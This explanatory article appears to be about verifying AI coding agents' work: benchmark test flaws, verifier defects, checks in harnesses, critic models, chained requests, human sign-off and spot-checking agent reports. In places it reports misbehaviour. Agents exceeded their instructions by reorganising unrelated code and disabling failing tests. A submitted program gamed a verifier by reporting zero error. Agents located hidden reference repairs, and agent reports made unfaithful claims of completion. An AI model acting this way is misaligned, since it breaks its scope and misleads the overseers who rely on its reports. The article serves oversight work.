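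METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a 34% acceptance rate, for example, counted as 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI contributions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the models' merge rates were about a third to a half of their test pass rates.

Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not solve the issue or damaged other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The rejections therefore do not mean that half of the passing patches were broken. Tests rarely measure verbosity or adherence to conventions, though both matter to whoever maintains the code. The share of patches with only code-quality problems grew between some generations of models.

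The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The exact share has probably changed, but a test suite still cannot check a convention that nobody has written a test for.

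### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also commonly reject correct work. METR's maintainers would have accepted a patch that the tests had rejected for only one of 27 issues, but people had already screened the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for unfair tests. Flaws remain in many of the problems that models keep failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

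In one of these problems, the agent had to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. An agent could solve the problem, give its function another name, and fail every test in the file. In another problem, the tests checked fixes for three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

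OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details that the task did not mention, and some descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task specified one space and the hidden test required two.

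Other SWE-Bench Pro tests were too lenient and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by the company Datacurve, in which the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve publishes a rival benchmark and used an AI model to judge which solutions were right, so its figures need more caution than the engineers' reviews.

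OpenAI says many of the strict tests came from pull requests, where developers wrote them to check one particular change they could see. The developers had no reason to allow for someone else's equally good solution. A coding agent's own tests may have the same problem if a team later uses them to judge a different implementation.

The software that runs the tests can also cause false rejections. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent correctly repaired the web framework Fiber and expanded an existing test to cover the repair. The developers' new test changed the same lines, so the evaluation program could not insert it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding new tests, and they recommend reporting "the test could not run" separately from "the test failed".

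### Twenty-eight faulty verifiers

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such errors. The researchers had agents revive scientific software that no longer ran and build engineering programs from written specifications. While preparing and auditing the hidden verifiers, they found 28 defects. Twenty-four caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

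Some verifiers required more accuracy than the specified method could deliver. Another required foreign-currency amounts to include a scale factor that the specification had never defined. The researchers noticed this when three models independently produced the same figures that contradicted the reference answer.

One false acceptance came from a pass mark of 90%. An agent's program had to convert 13 chip designs correctly, and it got full marks for converting 12, even though the verifier had proved the other result wrong. A 90% threshold may suit measurements with some expected error, but one proven counterexample is enough to show that the program is faulty.

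In the other case, agents had to write a fluid-flow simulator. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could get full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting its own error as zero. The verifier used the reported error instead of calculating it from the program's output, which is like accepting a coding agent's report of its work as evidence that the work is correct. Liu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier claim based on this task.

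The 24 to 2 split may overstate how much more common false rejections are, because people tend to investigate surprising failures but can easily miss surprising passes. Liu and colleagues recommend solving each task by the prescribed method to see whether the required result is attainable. They also investigate when separate solutions agree with each other but not with the reference. Such agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong, since Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can share a mistake.

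### How much of the accepted work is wrong

How much a developer can trust a passing result depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the agent's submissions are right. Suppose 70% of an agent's submissions are right, and the tests pass 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 700 are right and 665 of those pass, while the other 300 are wrong and 60 of those pass. The developer receives 725 passing submissions, of which 60, or about 8%, are wrong.

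In general, if *r* is the share of submissions that are right, *a* the share of right work that passes, and *b* the share of wrong work that passes, then the share of passing work that is wrong is

(1 − r)b / [ra + (1 − r)b]

The table keeps *a* at 95% and varies the other two.

| Submissions that are right | Wrong among passes, if 20% of wrong work passes | Wrong among passes, if 5% of wrong work passes |
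|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 10.9% |

The same test suite can therefore be adequate for routine changes but inadequate for difficult ones, where the agent is more often wrong. Wrong work may also pass more than 20% of the time. In the study by Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 44 patches that were wrong when judged by the developers' tests, and the crash check accepted 33 of them, or 75%.

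Many harnesses make the problem worse by sending failed work back to the agent until the tests pass. If every new attempt again has a 70% chance of being right, nearly all 1,000 tasks eventually pass, but about 83 of the accepted results are wrong instead of 60. More attempts cannot raise accuracy above 91.7%. Liu and colleagues cite Stroebl and colleagues (2024), who reach the same general conclusion that false acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

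The risk of accepting wrong code is higher when the agent cannot solve the task. If each wrong attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake. But the agent also sees which tests failed and can adjust its code to pass them, so the risk is not necessarily lower than 89%.

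### Writing acceptance criteria first

To lower the share of wrong work that passes, a team can start by writing acceptance criteria, the specific conditions the work has to meet. For the refund function, the criteria might be that a clerk can refund $500, that a clerk's attempt to refund $501 fails and no money leaves the account, and that the $501 refund succeeds after a manager approves it. Someone also has to decide how to handle two $300 refunds on one order. If the agent has these criteria before it starts, the approval rule is much harder to overlook.

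*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that when a model wrote and applied its criteria in a single step, it fitted them to the agent's behaviour. The researchers now generate the criteria from the task alone. They also found that AI-written criteria often contain requirements that nobody stated. An agent can draft the refund criteria, but someone who knows the refund policy needs to approve them. Even then, the criteria cover only the situations their authors thought of.

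### Hiding and protecting tests

A hidden test is one that the agent cannot see or change. SpecBench shows how much a visible test suite can miss. To avoid unfair rejections like those in SWE-Bench Pro, the developer should hide the test inputs but not the requirements. For example, the agent should know that refunds above $500 need approval, but it does not need to know that a test will try $612.40.

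Keeping a test hidden is difficult. Le and colleagues describe agents that found the original repair through a web search, in the project's history, or in a folder that the evaluation program had left readable. Looking through the history is sensible for a developer, so an agent that does it may not intend to cheat. Public tests can also leak into a model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. A hidden test also becomes less useful each time the harness reports its result to the agent, because the agent can adapt to the feedback.

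An alternative is to show the agent more of the tests, but the results are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The extra tests seemed to help when the agent could do the work and lacked only a signal that the combinations mattered.

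Tests can remain visible as long as the agent cannot weaken them. Many benchmarks run a project's tests from the same folder the agent edited, so an agent could change or delete a failing test. Republic World recommends keeping a separate set of tests for critical functions that the agent cannot modify without human approval. The harness can store these tests elsewhere and copy them in after the agent has finished. This is less convenient, because a legitimate change often requires a new expected result. If the business raises the refund limit to $1,000, the old test will reject correct code until somebody updates it. Protecting a test also doesn't help if the test was already too weak.

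### Checking that a test can fail

Like the state check for the missing database tables, a new test should fail before the agent changes the code. Each problem in SWE-bench has some tests that fail on the old code and pass after the original repair, plus regression tests that pass both before and after.

Checking that a test fails before a repair and passes after it shows only that the test can distinguish the old code from one accepted solution. The test that loads `get_annotation` fails before the repair but also rejects correct repairs that use another name. The check shows even less for a new feature. Even the test of a $20 refund will fail before anyone writes the refund function, so its failure doesn't show whether it covers the approval rule.

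Mutation testing is more demanding. A program plants small faults, called mutants, in the code one at a time and runs the tests on each. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant is a fault that the tests miss. In a refund function that does contain an approval check, the program might remove the check or change "more than 500" to "500 or more". If all the tests still pass, the developer knows which test to add.

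Otterson gave surviving mutants to an AI model and asked it to write tests that would kill them. Across four Python programs, with five repetitions each, the new tests killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed (95% confidence interval 59% to 94%). The quality of the first suite varied widely, and in repeated attempts on one program, the same model's initial tests killed between 50 and 168 mutants. Some survivors are harmless because the planted change doesn't affect what the program does, and identifying them takes time.

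Mutation testing measures tests against the existing code, which is a serious drawback when an agent wrote that code. It cannot remove an approval check that the agent never included. If the agent set the limit at $5,000, tests that enforce the wrong limit will kill mutants as well as correct tests. Otterson's procedure also discards generated tests that fail on the original code, on the assumption that the code is right. Applied to the faulty refund function, it would discard a correct test for the missing approval.

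## Where to put checks in the workflow and what they achieve

A good test or reviewer helps little if its result arrives after the agent has stopped working or after other code depends on the mistake. A harness can include a request for verification in the agent's initial instructions, send reminders during the work, or stop the agent when it tries to finish. It can also pass the result to a critic, a separate AI model that examines the work in a fresh context and returns its findings. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs across these four places.

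The study tested seven coding models from Chinese companies on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Each model had up to three attempts at each task under each design. With no added check, the agents solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. For each place in the workflow, the table shows how much the weakest and strongest designs changed the solve rate, in percentage points averaged over the models. Cost is a multiple of the cost with no added check, and includes the critic and any revisions it prompts.

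| Where the check enters | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders during work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 if the gate rejects the work | 1.48 to 1.56 if the gate rejects the work |
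| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The samples are small. On Terminal-Bench, one more or one fewer successful run changes a single model's score by about a point, so a two-point change for one model means little. The averages are steadier. However, the researchers chose the tasks partly for their room for improvement, so the gains on a company's ordinary work could be smaller.

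### Asking the agent to check its own work

The initial instruction was to run the finished work the way a user would, read the real output and fix whatever was wrong. It included a warning that rereading the code and finding no problems is not evidence that it works. Placing this text in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, raised scores by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench. Placing it at the end of the user's request raised the Terminal-Bench score by 1.2 points and lowered the SWE-bench score by 1.1.

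Agents rarely check their work as they go. In Terminal-Bench runs without reminders, they made a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the steps in which they edited files, before the next edit or the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the harness send a reminder after each edit or every few steps, at most four times per run. The agents then wrote less text overall, 14% to 25% less on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because they found mistakes before building on them.

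A reminder usually gets the agent to run a check, but not necessarily the right one. In one task, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query run about as fast as a reference solution, which took 0.61 seconds. It cut the running time from about four minutes to 0.76 seconds and confirmed that the output was unchanged, but declared the task done without comparing the query's speed with the reference solution's. In another task, Kimi K2.7 had to shorten lines in a document by replacing words with synonyms from a list. It checked that the document still compiled without layout warnings, but missed that some replacements broke the rules for permitted changes.

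### Completion gates

At a completion gate, the harness prevents the agent from finishing until it has made a further check. The agent's decision to stop is a poor substitute for this check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that one model submitted its work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them.

The gate's message makes a large difference. With an instruction to reread its changes, the agent typically took four to six more steps, and accuracy rose by less than a point on both benchmarks. Another gate rejected the agent's first attempt to finish, whether the work was right or wrong. The harness sent a message that an automated verification had found the task incomplete, although none had been run. Agents that received this message typically took 12 to 19 more steps and usually changed files again.

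The bluff worked fairly well. Its best version, which also interrupted agents that had used 80% of their time, added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. But runs with these gates cost about one and a half times as much as runs with no check, because the agents had to search for faults even in correct work. Zhang and colleagues recommend against asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end, since the gains are small for the cost.

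The interruption at 80% also matters because agents do not always reach the ordinary gates. Kimi reached them in only 50% to 65% of its runs. It also gained the least of any model from checking itself. On Terminal-Bench, ten of the 13 designs based on instructions, reminders or gates lowered Kimi's score, by up to 8.3 points. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 8.3 points when an automated gate prompted it to reread its changes and 10.7 when one prompted it to run them.

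### Extra checks that broke the work

Checking can do harm, as it did in one Terminal-Bench task. The agent had to set up a server that accepts code through Git and publishes the contents of two branches as web pages. After Kimi had built the server and summarised its work, the gate prompted it to run everything the way a real user would. Kimi wrote a test that added the word "unique" to both pages and pushed the changes to the live branches. The pages updated correctly, and Kimi reported that the whole workflow worked. But it left the test text in place, so the pages no longer had the required content and the task failed. In a run without the gate, Kimi restored the original text after testing and passed.

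Qwen3.7-Max, given only the initial instruction, failed the same task in a different way. To prepare for another test, it deleted the repository, which also removed the script that published the pages. It rebuilt both, but the final version did not work.

Both agents had followed a sensible instruction. The task had no separate test environment, so each agent ran its tests directly on what it was about to deliver. A harness can avoid this by giving the agent a disposable copy for its tests, or by comparing the delivered files before and after the last round of checks.

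### What a separate critic adds

The critic in these experiments was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model that reviewed the work of all seven coding models. It received the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs it also received the trajectory. It could run commands in the agent's workspace but was told not to alter the work, so it had to keep its own test files elsewhere. It listed the task's requirements, tested each one, and sent any objections back to the agent.

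In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite in Python an old COBOL program that keeps account balances in a file of fixed-width fields. The agent compared the two versions on valid and invalid transactions, found no difference, and declared the work finished. The critic then tried a payment larger than the buyer's balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL format has no room for, so the record was one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it, and passed the task. In a run without the critic, the same model declared success after its own comparisons and failed the task.

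All four critic designs raised the average score on both benchmarks, but not every model improved. On SWE-bench, Kimi gained 14 to 21 points, but DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 2 to 3 points under two designs and GLM-5.2 lost 3 points under one. Showing the critic the trajectory gave the two best results on Terminal-Bench but no consistent advantage on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

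Human raters also compared games, 3D scenes and other visual work from 18 tasks, without knowing which version had gone through a check. They preferred the versions with a critic by a net 13 to 24 percentage points, whereas instructions and reminders made the results slightly worse. But one model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of the preference for the critic, with net preferences of 71 to 92 points, while the other six models average about 4 to 13.

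The comparison does not isolate the value of a separate critic. The critic was a different model with a fresh context, but it also had much more detailed instructions than the agents received at the gates, including an instruction to look for places where a plausible solution would still be wrong. An agent with the same instructions might have found more of its own faults.

In the standard design, the harness also accepted the agent's next version without another review, so the critic improved the work but did not approve the final version.

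### Spotify's verifiers and judge

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, published in December 2025, describes a working system that combines several of these checks. Its agents make routine changes across thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify worries most about a pull request that passes every automated check but does the wrong thing, because engineers can easily miss such a change among thousands. An agent that fails to produce a pull request is its least serious concern.

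The agent receives a prompt, edits the code, and can call a general tool that verifies its changes. It has no information about what the tool does. The harness chooses verifiers based on the files in the project. If it finds `pom.xml`, for example, it activates the verifier for the build tool Maven. The verifiers check the formatting, build the software and run its tests. They return only the relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passed, so the agent does not have to search through pages of output.

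When the agent tries to finish, a completion gate runs all the relevant verifiers, whether or not the agent has already called them. If one fails, the harness does not open a pull request and shows the user an error. The agent cannot bypass the gate because it has no tool for pushing code, which is done by software outside its restricted environment.

At Spotify, an AI judge compares the changes with the original prompt after the other verifiers finish. Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked, such as reorganising unrelated code or disabling tests that failed intermittently. The build and test verifiers cannot catch a disabled test, because it no longer fails.

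Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected course in about half of those cases. But Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes it let through. Some of the apparent corrections may also have been responses to mistaken vetoes. The judge receives only the prompt and the changes, so it can detect unrequested edits but often can't determine whether the requested ones work.

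### Twenty requests in a row

Developers often give agents a series of requests, each of which builds on the code from the last. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens when nobody checks the work between requests. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An AI model wrote most of the requests, based on tests the original developers had added. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, with the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests record whether the work is correct, but the agent never sees the results.

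Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. Their success rates depend heavily on what one counts.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| One request passes, starting from correct code | About 95% on average |
| One request inside a chain passes, with no earlier failure left over | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| The code passes every test at the end of the chain | 51% on average |
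| Every request passes at once and nothing ever breaks | Just under 40% on average |

The second figure is much lower than the first mainly because one mistake can count against several requests. In the agents' first attempts, 73% of requests left every test passing, 9% introduced a new failure, and 18% introduced no new failure but left an old one in place. The 95% may also slightly overstate the agents' performance, since it covers only points in a chain that the agent could also reach with fully correct code of its own.

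Small error rates have a large effect over 20 requests. If an agent that has made no mistake so far makes one with probability *h* at each request, the chance that it completes all 20 without a mistake is

(1 − h)²⁰

Cuadron and Gupta measured mistake rates of roughly 3% to 6% per request, depending on the model. The chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake is therefore 0.97²⁰, or 54%, at the lower rate and 0.94²⁰, or 29%, at the higher one. This fits the measured results well, since the models completed between 28% and 56% of chains without a mistake. The calculation does not apply to the 51%, which also includes chains in which the agent broke something and happened to repair it during a later request.

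The calculation also qualifies the paper's main argument, that agents do badly on chains because they build on unnoticed mistakes. An agent that failed 5% of requests would complete only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains without a mistake, even if its mistakes never affected later work. To test whether mistakes do affect later work, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests twice, once on code that contained an unnoticed mistake and once on the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the requests on the faulty code and 5.6% on the correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% and 13.5%. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference that may be due to chance.

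Mistakes in earlier code therefore make later requests harder, but who wrote the code matters much less. When the earlier code had passed every test, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of less than four points for every model.

### Why the agents did not notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this gave little protection against failure. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

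In one example, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. The eighth request was to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function. Two of them had to turn the function into a command when used alone, and the agent's code did this correctly. The ninth request was to let programmers combine the decorators. The agent, now in a new conversation, sensibly looked for existing behaviour to preserve. It saw that the latest commit, its own work from the eighth request, had only just introduced the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It then rewrote the decorators so that the two from before no longer created a command on their own. The new feature worked and all the relevant visible tests passed, but two hidden tests from the eighth request failed, and nothing later in the chain fixed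 the failures.

This kind of failure is common. In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure was in something that had worked before, and in 85% of those cases, an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed it. If the harness had saved acceptance tests for the eighth request where the agent would run them, the agent would probably have noticed the problem at once.

### One message from outside

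Cuadron and Gupta then tested how little outside help would be enough. Whenever the hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the harness sent the agent a message that external verification had failed, with no details about what was wrong. The agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request.

The share of chains that ended with fully working code rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point. That share rose for every model, from 35% to 41% on average. Each repair started in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out what the earlier code did before it could fix it. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending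 on the model.

The message came from hidden tests, so it followed almost every real failure and was rarely sent by mistake. Any verifier a company could build will be less accurate, so 59% is probably close to the best result such a bare message can achieve with these agents.

A more specific message helps the agent repair many more failures. When the harness also named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failures in one round, compared with 17% after the bare message. Repeating the bare message up to four times raised the repair rate to only 29%. However, naming the tests also led the agent to change more code, and 12% of these repairs broke something that had worked, compared with 7% after the bare message.

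### Useful critics and unreliable reviewers

A harness without hidden tests could use another AI model to judge whether the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta also tested this, and their results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Ten models reviewed finished implementations, half of which were correct, and gave the right verdict only 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

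The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Critics in the study by Zhang and colleagues | Reviewers in BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What they saw | The task, the changes and sometimes the trajectory | A finished implementation, with no sign of its author |
| What they could run | The delivered work and their own tests | The delivered work and their own tests |
| What they reviewed | Whatever the agent delivered | Equal numbers of right and wrong implementations, in matched pairs |
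| What they returned | Specific objections, which the agent could act on | Accept, reject or no decision |
| How success was measured | Tasks solved after the agent's revision | Agreement with the hidden tests |

Both groups could run code, so that does not explain the difference. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench ran tests in at least 94% of cases, but their tests correctly distinguished the right implementation from the wrong one in at most 13% of pairs. Most of the wrong implementations came from agents that had already tested their work and fixed the easy faults. Some of these implementations broke a feature from an earlier request, which a reviewer that checks only the current request is unlikely to notice.

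Some of the "wrong" implementations may have done what the request said. An AI model re-examined 1,733 of the 4,787 failures in the agents' first attempts, mostly because an earlier analysis had flagged the tests as possibly faulty. It labeled 795 of them as cases where a hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it, though these labels are uncertain.

The most important difference is probably what happens after the verdict, because a critic can miss most faults and still be useful if the agent repairs some of those it catches. Suppose agents complete 100 tasks and get 45 wrong, roughly as on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, rejected 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would reject about ten of the wrong results and four of the right ones. If the agent then repaired half of the ten and broke none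 of the four, the number of solved tasks would rise from 55 to 60. That is close to the smallest gain from a critic on Terminal-Bench, even though this reviewer would have accepted 35 wrong results. The weakest reviewers rejected only about 5% of wrong work and would add roughly one solved task under the same assumptions.

The two studies are therefore compatible. An AI critic can be worth using because it raises objections the agent can test, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is right.

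The review test is also relevant to whether an agent should review its own work. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but 37% to 52% of those by other models, although they did not know who had written the code. They may prefer their own code, or they may have interpreted the request the same way when writing and reviewing.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

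A more expensive check can still pay for itself if it leads to enough additional solved tasks. On SWE-bench, the best critic design lowered the cost per solved task by at least 5%. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design raised it by at most 7%, and the best completion gate raised it by 44% to 59%.

More review brings smaller and smaller gains. In a separate Terminal-Bench test by Zhang and colleagues, one review led to 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per run. Four rounds of review raised this to 66.1% at $0.77, and four critics working in parallel reached 65.8% at $0.62. The parallel critics cost less than four rounds because the agent received all their objections together and revised its work once. Extra rounds can also lower accuracy. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

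Ordinary tests are far cheaper. A run of the hidden tests in BOBA-Bench took a median of 16 to 17 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing time, not counting the considerable cost of writing them. It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and call the AI judge only once they pass, as Spotify does.

A late objection may be useless even if it is correct. In one Terminal-Bench run, the critic found that a program did not finish its clean-up work after a user cancelled it. GLM-5.2 started a repair but reached the 45-minute limit before finishing. A harness with a fixed time limit has to reserve enough time for the repair as well as the review.

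False alarms do little harm if they are rare. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by randomly rejecting correct work in chains where the agent kept the same conversation throughout. GPT-5.6 completed 44% of these chains with no outside messages and 60% with a message after every real failure. Completion fell to 58% when the harness also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and to 47% when it rejected half of them. In about 97% of the false alarms, the agent changed its code and the tests still passed.

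With one false alarm in ten, unnecessary repairs broke a working test 4% to 11% of the time when agents received the alarm in a new conversation, compared with 1% to 2% on average when they still had the original one. If possible, a harness should therefore return objections to the session that wrote the code.

### Human sign-off

Teams can also require a person to approve a change before it goes ahead. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

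An experienced reviewer can notice problems that tests miss, as METR's maintainers did, but every change then has to wait for someone who is already short of time. Cuadron and Gupta also point to research suggesting that teams are reviewing agents' work less closely than before. If a senior engineer approves dozens of changes a day out of habit, the rule delays work and adds little protection.

A sign-off rule is a gate only if a refusal stops the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the change. A team can check which it has by rejecting a harmless test change and then trying to deploy it.

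The timing of human checks also matters, and Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run or try out a feature before they ask for anything that depends on it. A senior engineer who first sees the work after the twentieth request has to deal with every earlier mistake that the agent has built on. Even a bare report that something was wrong led to more working software, so the reviewer does not need to diagnose the fault, though a description of what went wrong would help more.

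Amazon's reported rule depends on the seniority of the engineer who submits the change, but a rule can instead depend on the type of change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting its record in one class toward another, and permanently requiring human approval for some actions. A company might let an agent merge documentation fixes on its own after a long record of good ones, but that record wouldn't justify letting it delete customer data without approval.

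## Spot-checks: which facts to check and how many

A senior engineer who signs off on dozens of AI-assisted changes a day cannot verify every claim in every work report. The realistic alternative is to spot-check a few chosen facts. A team can use spot-checks to estimate how reliable an agent's reports are in general, for example when deciding how much authority to give the agent. A developer can also use them to try to catch a particular false claim before acting on it.

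The two uses need different samples. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of American public companies, lets an auditor examine every item, pick specific items because they are large, unusual or risky, or draw a sample to learn about the whole set. It warns that results from specifically chosen items "cannot be projected to the entire population." If a developer checks the five riskiest claims in a report and finds two false, it doesn't follow that 40% of the agent's claims are false. A random sample can give a good estimate of the overall error rate but still miss the one claim that matters today.

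### How many random checks it takes

If a share *p* of an agent's claims is false and someone checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 5% of claims are false, it takes 59 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. As agents improve and make fewer false claims, more checks are needed, reaching 299 when 1% are false. These figures hold only if the checker recognises every false claim they check. If they recognise only half, they need 119 checks instead of 59.

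By the same calculation, a team that finds no false claims in 59 random checks can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the agent's claims are false. An estimate of the actual rate has the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of claims that are false and n is the number checked. If 20% of individual claims are false, roughly the share in the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, checking 100 claims gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and checking 400 gives about four. The claims should come from many different reports, because a single misunderstanding can make several claims in one report false.

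Spot-checks help much less when a developer has only one report to accept or reject. Suppose the report makes 40 claims and two are false. Five random checks miss both with probability (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%, so they catch at least one only 24% of the time.

| Claims checked out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of the two false claims | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
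| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 31 | 95% | 60% |
| 39 | 100% | 95% |

Reaching 95% takes 31 checks, so the developer might as well check everything. Knowing that 37% of sampled reports contained an unfaithful claim doesn't help much, since it doesn't show whether this report is one of them. Random checks are therefore a poor way to protect a single decision, though they are a good way to measure an agent. If one claim in the report could cause serious damage, choosing it deliberately guarantees that it is checked, while five random checks would include it only one time in eight.

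### Critical facts

A critical fact is one that, if false, would change what someone merges, deploys, deletes or builds on. This definition follows Yang and colleagues' advice that reviewers concentrate on the claims that determine such decisions. For example, a false statement that a fix is in a pull request can change a decision, but a miscounted folder rarely does.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples asks an agent to move customers' saved addresses to a new database table. The agent finishes and recommends deleting the old table. Its report contains these claims, among others:

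| Claim | Harm if it is false | Can the shop undo the harm? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every address is in the new table | Deleting the old table destroys customers' data | Only if a backup exists | Minutes, for a query that finds old addresses with no match |
| The production site runs the new version | New addresses keep going into the old table | Yes, but someone has to merge the data | Seconds, to compare commit hashes |
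| The change is in pull request 214 | The next release leaves it out | Yes, with another release | Seconds |
| The checkout was slow because of the old table | The team may optimise the wrong thing | Yes, apart from the lost time | Hours, for an experiment that isolates the cause |
| The linter found no problems | A formatting error enters the main version | Yes, in minutes | Seconds |
| The agent changed 14 files | Practically none | Not needed | Seconds |

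(A linter is a program that looks for style errors and likely mistakes in code.)

The first claim needs a complete check before anyone deletes anything, because the deletion could do permanent damage. The second is also critical to the deletion, because the old version, if it is still running, may add addresses to the old table after the comparison has passed. The developer should therefore check which version is running before comparing the tables. The pull request takes seconds to check, and the harness can run the linter automatically after every change. The file count can go unchecked.

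The claim about the slow checkout is harder to prioritize because it takes the most effort to check but is critical only if someone plans further work around it. Until then, the developer can leave it untested and label it as a guess.

A rough rule can settle the order. A check is worth making if

q × d × H > c

where *q* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* the harm that an early discovery would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Say there is a 5% chance that the claim about the production site is false, the check is certain to reveal it, and repairing the data later would take ten hours. The check then saves 30 minutes on average and takes less than one. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but the harm often varies so much between claims that crude guesses are enough.

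Random checks are useful here because past samples of similar work provide an estimate of *q*, which other evidence can adjust. The reports that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that a claim of completion deserves more suspicion than an admission of failure. If a detector flags a claim as doubtful, that can raise the estimate further.

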